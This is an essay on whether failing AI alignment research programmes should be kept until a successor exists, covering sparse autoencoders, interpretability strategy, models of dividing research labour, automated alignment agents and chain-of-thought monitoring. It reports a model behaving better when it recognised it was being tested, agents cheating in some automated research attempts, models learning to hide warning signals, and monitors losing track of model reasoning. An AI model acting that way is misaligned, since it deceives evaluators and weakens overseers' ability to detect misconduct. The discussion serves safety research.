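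The larger change came in 2024. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said its new priority was public communication and policy, though it would continue to support some technical research. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) called it "very unlikely" that alignment researchers would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and said the release of ChatGPT had made people more willing to discuss the danger. By December 2024, MIRI considered such a catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It still supported some alignment research, but "much less than before", according to a member of its communications team.

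Policy work responds to the same danger as alignment research, but it is not a rival answer to the technical question. An international halt would give researchers more time, but it would not tell them how to align an AI system. MIRI had moved most of its effort away from a problem that it still regarded as unsolved. It wrote in the 2024 update that if an old belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, "we should just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on." As a rule of conduct, this is nearly the opposite of the replacement thesis.

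### How a sparse autoencoder works

Other alignment researchers take trained networks as they are and try to work out what they compute. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list. The network represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list, and only a few directions are active at once.

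If the hypothesis is true, one should be able to split activations into a few meaningful parts. Researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate a list of activations x as

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a learned direction, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. A direction and its strength together make up a "latent". In the standard version, training minimises

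‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

averaged over many examples. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous active latents, with λ setting the balance between them. Many newer versions limit the number of active latents more directly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, turned lists of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 latents, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Ideally, a person can look at the texts that activate a latent and name the concept it stands for. Early work found latents for DNA sequences and for legal language.

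This agenda fits Lakatos's description of a research programme quite closely. Its hard core is the assumption that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. Its protective belt contains the choices of training data, number of latents and penalty.

### The comparison with simpler probes

By early 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had done a lot of work on sparse autoencoders, but had no list of a model's true concepts to check them against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked for a practical task on which a good autoencoder should help. They chose detecting whether a user intends harm, even when the user adds a "jailbreak", wording meant to make a model ignore its restrictions.

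Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the probe can use every activation, the team expected it to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They thought a probe restricted to a few autoencoder latents would find the concepts that mattered and do better on unfamiliar prompts. Lakatos wanted programmes to make new predictions like this one, which could turn out to be wrong.

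The team worked with Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and held out 3,850 from other datasets for testing, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some of the prompts looked harmful but were harmless, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question. The team scored each probe by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

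The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single-latent probes did much worse and could not fit the training examples. Probes with about twenty latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

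Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra training. The autoencoder was therefore losing information that mattered for recognising harmful intent in new settings.

The autoencoders did help the team clean the training data. One of the most useful latents for telling the two sets of training prompts apart seemed to respond to question marks, and the team discovered that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the comparison. The linear probe benefited from the cleaning too, so the results slightly understate what the autoencoders contributed.

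In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said that their own results would not have been enough to change course, and that other groups' negative results had also influenced them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had compared autoencoder probes with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using settings with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar examples. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recalled that promising results had repeatedly disappeared when they found a stronger baseline, although they had wanted autoencoders to win.

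### Whether the test was fair

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the harmful-intent test did not bear on the main claims for autoencoders. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise much better. The experiment tested a further assumption, that classifiers work better on new data if they depend on only a few concepts. If Marks is right, the disappointing result was fairly likely even if autoencoders worked as well as their supporters hoped, so it is only weak evidence against them.

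Smith and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the autoencoders might have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly. They said it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. A member of the team replied to Marks that he had also considered autoencoders' failures on other tasks, their known defects and how contrived most of their successes seemed. He argued that good uses should have been easier to find if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped.

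This reply is strong against the hope that autoencoders would transform interpretability, which implies success on many tasks, but weaker against more modest claims. Marks himself valued them as an approximate tool. He had helped use them to remove gender-related latents from a classifier whose judgements depended partly on people's gender, without needing examples labelled for gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems.

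Linear probes were a rival to autoencoders for detecting harmful intent, and the team found that they worked better. But probes need labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. They do not provide a list of the concepts in a network, which was the larger goal of the work on autoencoders. The team could consider other unsupervised methods for that goal, but related techniques it had tried shared many of the same weaknesses.

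The team still considered interpreting the concepts inside language models a crucial problem. It said it might return to autoencoders if somebody found a promising direction or solved some of their main difficulties. Meanwhile, it planned to study how models change during training, how deception works in models trained to deceive, and how models that reason at length reach their answers. This is close to shelving in Kuhn's sense, although Kuhn had in mind a whole field setting a problem aside, and here only one team did so.

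### Repairs, random directions and continued use

Some groups kept trying to improve the method. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argued that autoencoders trained on all kinds of text use up their limited capacity on common, generic patterns. They trained theirs only on medical text and reported better reconstruction. In Lakatos's terms, they revised the programme's protective belt without changing its hard core.

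In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found some support for this diagnosis, but they also found that good reconstruction, the usual measure of success, is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so they could check what an autoencoder found. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers believe they are in real models, the reconstructions from all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of the autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which fixes the exact number of active latents for each example, recovered 43%.

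They then tested whether training mattered much on real language models. In some autoencoders they fixed the directions at random, and in others they fixed the part that determines when each latent is active. In a third kind, the directions could move only a limited distance from random starting points. On standard tests these restricted versions scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of their latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted changes to a model's behaviour.

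These results undermine the tests, but they do not show that trained autoencoders find nothing. The third kind could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees, which allows a lot of learning in a space of thousands of dimensions. The four types also differed on the artificial data, which suggests that better designs may help. Defenders of autoencoders now need evidence from tests that a largely random version would fail.

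Google DeepMind continued to supply autoencoders to other researchers. In December 2025, its interpretability team released a large collection covering every layer of ten versions of Gemma 3, and repeated in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that fundamental research on such tools was no longer a priority. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) explained the release as a response to a surge of work that used autoencoders to study how models carry out complicated tasks. Google DeepMind (2025) hoped people would use the collection to audit AI agents and study jailbreaks. The team no longer gave priority to the pursuit of autoencoder research but still supported the use of autoencoders, a distinction Kline drew for classical mechanics. The separation was incomplete, because the team built recent improvements into the new autoencoders.

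### From full explanation to practical aims

The same Google DeepMind team announced a broader change at the start of December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had once aimed at complete reverse engineering, which means working out everything a network computes and how. The team said it had moved over the previous year towards solving particular safety problems by whatever method was simplest. It would judge progress by results on "proxy tasks", which are experiments with current models that resemble problems it expects with future ones.

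The researchers were disappointed with their own and others' progress toward the ambitious goal. Autoencoders still made reconstruction errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disabled one part of a network to see what it did, other parts sometimes compensated and hid the effect. Existing methods struggled with newer models that reason at length and use other software. Those models also behaved in more interesting ways, which gave researchers better problems to work on.

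Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example from the AI company Anthropic in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's tests of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations connected with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The subtraction might have caused some of the misbehaviour, though Nanda's team thought this unlikely. If the team is right, the researchers fixed an important safety test while understanding very little of the model.

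Under the heading "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", Google DeepMind's researchers answered that, strictly speaking, they were. They said their real goal was for the arrival of AGI to go well, which did not require nearly complete reverse engineering. They wanted the ambitious work to remain one approach among several, and did not call it useless or ask everyone to stop.

The team replaced complete reverse engineering with a collection of smaller problems and a different standard for judging research. If the original problem was how to make AI safe, the team kept it and changed its method, but if the problem was how neural networks work, the team had stopped looking for a full answer. Learning to suppress one kind of behaviour does not provide that answer. Either way, the team did not abandon an established theory, because complete reverse engineering had only ever been a hope.

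*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda and estimated that it had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. That is a sizeable group for a small field, but other researchers were still working towards full explanations of how models work.

### The case for continuing

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues described another way to pursue the ambitious goal. They trained new language models in which most connection weights were zero, so each part was linked to only a few others. They then removed everything a model did not need for a given task and studied the small circuit that remained. Parts of these circuits often matched natural concepts, and people could follow the connections between them.

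Leo Gao, the first author, answered the pragmatists on 5 December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he said gave only his personal opinion. He compared their approach to debugging a program by printing occasional messages, when a proper debugger would reveal mistaken assumptions all at once. He also argued that future AI will probably be very different from present models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

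Gao disagreed that ambitious research lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a network's activations with what their explanation predicts and see how much worse the network performs. He wrote that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures, so the field has plenty of room to improve. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each containing 64 channels. His group could later explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

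The newer work made real progress in simplicity, but the comparison favours it because Gao's group built its models to be easier to interpret. Gao acknowledged the difference and guessed that people could extend the techniques to existing models. Google DeepMind's team had seen no sign that training interpretable models would become efficient enough for the most advanced systems. Gao accepted that his present method could not reach that scale, but he hoped researchers could learn how to understand a larger model by fully understanding a small one.

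One reader replied to Gao that full human understanding of a large network is impossible because no one could hold all its detail in mind. The reader asked how ambitious researchers who settle for less differ from pragmatic ones. Another reader thought the ambitious approach would remain useful for longer, because developers who train a model against a simple warning signal may teach it to hide the signal, whereas a deeper explanation might let them correct the cause.

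*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises another objection to the new standard. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and if researchers keep only those that beat methods that need fewer, they will select for performance on a task and may lose the work that produces understanding. A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many already did.

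The two sides therefore disagree about which results should count as success, and better experiments alone will not settle that. Kuhn would see this as typical of a field that has no paradigm yet. Lakatos would think it healthier than having one dominant agenda, because when some researchers abandon an approach, others are still trying it. Research towards full explanation continued in 2026. *AlgZoo*, a post from January, was about uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters (adjustable numbers), and a workshop on applying statistical physics to ambitious interpretability had taken place by June.

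## Whether to stop work before a successor exists

Deciding that a theory is false does not settle whether to keep working on it. When Barry Marshall and Robert Warren first proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most research favoured acid as the cause, but their idea was well worth investigating. A theory can also be right and leave little work to do. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, a short book on how scientists choose what to work on, borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nickles. David Hilbert's results on algebraic invariants and Watson and Crick's structure of DNA both solved old problems, but Hilbert's results ended a research programme, while the structure of DNA opened a new field.

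Philosophers of science call an idea "pursuitworthy" if it deserves further work. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out that an idea can be worth pursuing without the internal consistency and agreement with the evidence that people would require before accepting it. Anomalies that justify disbelieving an idea therefore don't show by themselves that work on it should stop. Researchers also need to know what else they could do and how much time they have.

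### Judging whether a programme deserves more work

In 1977 Laudan proposed that scientists may always pursue the research tradition with the highest rate of progress, meaning the number of new problems it solves in a given time. This explains why chemists took up John Dalton's atomic theory even though an older theory of chemical affinities had far more successes. It also seems to give a reason to leave a programme that has stopped solving problems.

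The difficulty with Laudan's test is that a slow rate of progress may not last. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of general relativity. After about ten productive years, research on it stagnated from 1925 to 1955 and left the mainstream of physics, then revived in the mid-to-late 1950s. Anyone who had applied the test in 1940 would have given the theory up. Progress was slow partly because few people were working on it, so someone using the test can mistake neglect for failure. The result also depends on the period chosen. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, which looks like poor progress over a decade but an unremarkable gap when the successes of the previous century are included.

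According to Fischer, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer think an idea deserves pursuit if it could become consistent, closely connected and explanatory, even if it is none of these yet. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift qualified in the early twentieth century because one claim might explain both the matching coastlines and the matching fossils of different continents. Šešelja and Straßer also require a "programmatic character", meaning a framework for tackling known problems. This requirement is a useful test for a failing programme without a rival. If its members can say what they would try next and why it might work, they have a reason to continue that does not depend on its past results.

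Will Fleisher adds that some good reasons for pursuing a theory are not evidence for it. For example, a theory that people can test cheaply and decisively is worth testing even if they expect it to fail. He excludes trivial reasons, such as a scientist's preference for the laboratory nearer a sandwich shop, even if eating there improves her work. Fischer replies that practical considerations do count once they make a large enough difference to research, though they are reasons to work in a certain place and not merits of the theory. Trained staff and working equipment, for instance, can justify continuing a programme for a while without making it any more likely to be right.

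Jamie Shaw is more sceptical. He argues that choosing between projects is a matter of taste in "luxury science", which, unlike urgent science, has no practical or moral deadline. According to Fischer, Shaw cites studies which found that reviewers' scores predict the later success of the work to some degree over periods of less than five years, but not over longer ones. Fischer answers that foundational research has deadlines of its own, because a field that pauses may lose the people who could restart it. Either way, research on preventing a near-term danger is urgent in Shaw's sense, so he too would expect people to give reasons for their choices.

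Duerr and Fischer treat the decision as one about costs and benefits. In Fischer's notation, the value of pursuing a project R is

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

where EEG is the expected gain in knowledge, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and C is the cost. Nobody can usually calculate this, since knowledge and money have no common unit. But the formula separates two questions. One is whether a project is worth its cost at all, which researchers can answer without a rival. The other is whether it is a better use of their time than something else, and that something else need not address the same problem. A chemist whose theory is failing may do well to turn to botany. For this reason the replacement thesis is much less plausible as a rule about work than as a rule about belief.

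### What a field loses by stopping

The most obvious loss when a field stops work is its skills. Particle physicists worry about what will happen if no large machine follows the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. Fischer asks which experiments young physicists would then train on. A ten-year pause might set the field back by much more than ten years, because people would first have to relearn their predecessors' skills. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, discusses the related practical difficulty of moving scientists from one method to another, and concludes that a field must plan its training and recruitment well.

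Programmes can also recover, as general relativity did, and as machine translation did after the ALPAC report ended most American funding. A bad decade is therefore weak evidence about a programme's long-term prospects. But these recoveries do not establish that stopping is usually a mistake, because nobody has counted the programmes that people continued for decades without success.

A poor method may be the only one people have. This is a good reason to keep using it and to keep a few people who can maintain it. It is a weaker reason to develop it further, since more work on a method that has stopped improving may not make it better.

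### What a field loses by carrying on

People who are busy repairing a programme are not looking for its successor. According to Eli Lichtenstein, as reported by Fischer, Copernicus judged that further revision was unlikely to make Ptolemy's system both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better starting from a different idea. If he had waited for a developed rival before changing his work, he would have been waiting for the one he later produced himself.

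However, repairing an old theory and searching for its successor are rarely completely separate. Heisenberg built his new mechanics partly out of the old quantum theory. Someone who abandoned that theory in 1923 would have been free to search for a successor but might not have known where to look.

A failing programme can also give false assurance, particularly if its purpose is to keep people safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that most sciences correct their mistakes through later experiments. Alignment researchers may not have that chance, because developers who trust a mistaken safety assessment could deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. The physicists who stayed with vortex atoms wasted some of their own time but did not lead anyone to take a risk.

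In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, for example, Anthropic said that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It kept auditing and added evaluations for the behaviour it had missed. That seems right, since the audits might still catch other problems. The danger came from what people inferred from a clean result, and they can correct that inference without ending the research.

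### Dividing the work

A field can continue one line of research while beginning another if different people work on each. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a scientific community should distribute its members and whether it might want a minority to stay with a theory that is probably false. His models start from how a project's chance of success rises as more people join it. The first few people usually add more than the last few.

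Suppose ten scientists have two independent methods for solving a problem. With n people, the first method succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) and the second with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). If all ten use the first method, their chance of success is about 60%. If six use the first and four use the second, the chance that at least one method succeeds is about 67%. But a scientist who wants to use the better method will choose the first.

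Kitcher suggested that a desire for credit can help. Suppose the people on a successful method share the credit equally. When all ten work on the first method, each can expect 6% of the credit. The first person to move to the second method can expect 10%. A second person also gains by moving, from 6.7% to 7.5%, but a third would lose. With two people on the second method, the community's chance of success is about 66%, which is nearly the best possible, even though nobody is trying to improve it.

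Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, arguing that this rule is well suited to spreading people efficiently across research programmes. But Michael Weisberg says, on a web page about the *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon found qualitatively different behaviour after slightly weakening two of the models' key assumptions. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, also objects that the rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments. A failing programme can then survive on unchecked results, such as many candidate-gene findings.

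The models are also harder to apply when there is no rival. In them, people can describe the available projects and estimate how much each additional person would contribute. A field with one failing programme has no second method to join, so people would have to look for one, and nobody knows how the chance of finding one depends on how many people look. Searchers may also get no credit for years, or ever, so the desire for credit might draw too few people to the search, and funders may have to pay for it deliberately.

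### Staying compared with searching

Suppose ten people work on a failing programme and solve its problem at a rate of 0.02 a year, or roughly a 2% chance in any one year. If they stop and search instead, they find a successor at a rate of 0.2 a year and then solve the problem at a rate of 0.3 a year. The average wait is 50 years if they stay and a little over eight if they search, with five years to find the successor and just over three to solve the problem.

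Averages do not settle the matter if the team has a deadline. If the team stays and solves the problem at a constant rate a, the probability that it succeeds within t years is

P(stay) = 1 − e^(−at)

If it searches, it has to complete two steps in sequence. It might find the successor at any moment before the deadline, and then has only the remaining time to use it. Adding up all these possibilities gives

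P(search) = 1 − [r × e^(−st) − s × e^(−rt)] / (r − s)

where s is the rate of finding a successor and r is the rate of solving the problem with it, provided that s and r differ.

The table also includes a team that splits in half, on the assumption that five people progress at half the rate of ten and that everybody moves to the successor once somebody finds it.

| Deadline | All stay | All search | Half stay, half search |
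|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| One year | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Five years | 9.5% | 34% | 24% |

Staying gives the better chance of success if the deadline is less than about nine months away, and searching gives the better chance if it is later. For short periods, the chance of success by staying is roughly 0.02t. The chance by searching is roughly half of s × r × t², or 0.03t², because both steps have to fit into the time available. Doubling a short deadline therefore roughly doubles the chance of success by staying but quadruples the chance by searching.

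A team can do better than either policy if it can return to the old programme. With these rates, it should search until about four and a half months remain and then go back if it has found nothing. Over one year, this raises its chance of success to 2.9%. The calculation assumes that the team can go back without delay, which is possible only if it has kept its skills and tools.

Splitting the team is never the best choice in the table, but it has advantages that the table leaves out. If the last few people on a project add little, as Kitcher assumed, moving them slows the project less. Splitting also helps when people doubt that a successor exists. If there is a 28% chance that one exists, staying and searching each succeed about 9.5% of the time over five years, while splitting succeeds 10.1% of the time.

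The conclusions depend on rates that nobody can measure well. Over five years, searching remains better as long as the search rate is above about 0.043 a year, less than a quarter of the assumed value. The successor must also solve the problem about three times as fast as the old programme. If the old programme's rate has been underestimated and is really 0.1 a year, staying is better even over five years, with a 39% chance of solving the problem. If those who stay might also come across the successor, at a rate of 0.05 a year, their chance over five years doubles to 19%. The case for searching over a long period can therefore hold despite large errors in these rates, but the case for searching over one year cannot, and it fails if the chance that a successor exists is below 78%.

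Failure to imagine a successor does not by itself show that the search rate is low. How much it shows depends on how hard people have looked, as with the no-alternatives argument.

### Short deadlines and automated research

Many alignment researchers believe that they have little time before AI systems become much more capable. The example suggests that the less time they have, the more they should improve the methods they already use. MIRI's leaders reasoned almost the other way and dropped their main project partly because they thought time was short. Both can be right, because a deadline is a reason to stay with a programme only if the programme has some real chance of meeting it. If the old programme's rate is 0.005 a year instead of 0.02, searching is better whenever more than about two months remain, instead of nine.

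The example also shows why teams that search gain most from a delay. Extending the deadline from one year to five raises the chance of success by about 7 percentage points for a team that stays and about 32 for one that searches. An agreement to slow AI development would therefore help a field more if it had already begun looking for new approaches.

Automation might have a similar effect. If AI systems made every step ten times as fast, one year would allow as much work as ten years do now, and the ranking of staying and searching would reverse after about four weeks. But they may not speed up every step equally. If they made work on the old programme and the search for a successor ten times as fast, but left work on the successor unchanged, staying would succeed 18% of the time over one year and searching 15%.

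The best recent evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known failures in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and posted the score for the others to see. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

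Chen and colleagues used three to five tests to measure how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve on every test. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 5% of the gap scores about 23%, although the ordinary average is 35%, and a method that makes no improvement on one test scores zero. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test hidden from the agents, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

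For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the distance and the humans 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it includes some luck. The agents' cost advantage is clearer. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

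It is less clear that the agents were searching for anything like a successor. For a given failure they mostly settled on one kind of method, usually the one that dominated the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. This is closer to Kuhn's puzzle-solving than to looking for a new framework. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model rated as novel, the agents' ideas became more unusual and, by that measure, more novel than the human ones. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

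The experiment also depended on already having good tests. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that people can already measure, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, and agents could not try hundreds of ideas against those failures. They caught agents cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, though none of those attempts became a reported method.

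A new alignment programme would probably need new measures of success as well as new methods. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute include choosing which research directions to support among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They also argue that agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Automation could then supply many more apparent successors without making it easier to recognise a real one. If agents find candidates ten times as fast but each is only a tenth as likely to be good, the team will find good ones no faster and will lose time on the failures.

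### Relying on a method that is getting weaker

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, developers read this reasoning for signs of misconduct, usually with the help of another model. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to a later Gizmodo article.

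On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its documentation, as quoted by The Stack, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company nonetheless extended monitoring to all public use in which the model operates other software, although this required significant computing power. The company treats training the model to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It also wants to preserve readable reasoning, and said that researchers need ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning.

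OpenAI has therefore kept using the method, continued to work on it and called for others, without a full replacement. Each decision needs its own justification. Using the method is the easiest to defend, because a monitor that catches some misconduct is better than none, as long as people do not trust it too much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misbehaving, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of misconduct, a clean report lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 30%, a clean report lowers the chance to about 7%. The weaker monitor is still informative, but anyone who trusts its reports as much as the stronger one's will greatly underestimate the danger.

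OpenAI reported that in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the fall could be due to the monitor rather than the model, so evidence from other methods would be more convincing.

### Four policies

A field could keep every programme until it has a replacement. This rule protects skills and avoids closing a programme that is about to recover. It is sensible for methods in use, provided that people keep measuring how well they work, and for research with a very short deadline. As a general rule for research it has a serious defect, because it makes finding a replacement the condition for stopping but gives nobody the job of finding one. In the worked example, the rule reduces the chance of success over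 five years from 34% to 9.5%.

People can also fix a date or a result in advance and stop if the programme has not succeeded by then. Years of failure are evidence against a programme because people seldom know its rate of success. If they knew the rate and it was constant, five years of failure would not change the chance of success in the sixth. Suppose they think a programme is equally likely to be good, with a rate of 0.3 successes a year, or poor, with a rate of 0.02. After two years without success, the chance that it is good falls from 50% to 36%, and after five years to 20%. Choosing the date beforehand makes it harder for people who have invested years in the work to explain each failure away. The studies that Shaw cites suggest setting it less than five years ahead, since reviewers predict poorly beyond that.

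Fixed deadlines would have counted against general relativity and machine translation. Requiring a fixed result can also mislead if it tests the wrong thing, as Marks thought Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders did. The best choice is a result that a sound programme would very probably achieve and a failing one would not. If it is set in advance, people can debate whether the test is fair before they know who will benefit from it.

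Keeping a small team on the old programme only slightly reduces the chance of finding a successor. If two of ten people stay and eight search, the chance of success over five years is about 30%, compared with 34% if everybody searches. The difference is smaller still if the first two people do more than a fifth of the useful work. The team that stays can teach others, maintain existing tools and notice if new techniques revive the programme. It also makes it possible for the others to return as a deadline approaches. But this works only where a small group can do something useful. Two people can develop a mathematical theory, for example, but cannot run a particle collider. A small team may also struggle to recruit, and its members have an interest in reporting that the programme is about to recover.

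The easiest policy is to shelve a programme and leave good records. The records should include the data, the tools, the failed attempts, the reasons for stopping and the developments that would justify starting again. Without the last two, a newcomer has to guess why people left, as happened with memory transfer. Records may also become more useful as AI agents do more research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from their experiment on sycophancy, the agents' score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though the researchers ran each version only once.

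Records preserve a theory better than a craft. A physicist in 1955 could learn general relativity from print, but learning to operate a complicated machine usually requires working beside someone who has done it. Records also don't help if nobody else can read them, as with MIRI's private research. Google DeepMind published autoencoders, which makes it much easier to return to work on them later.
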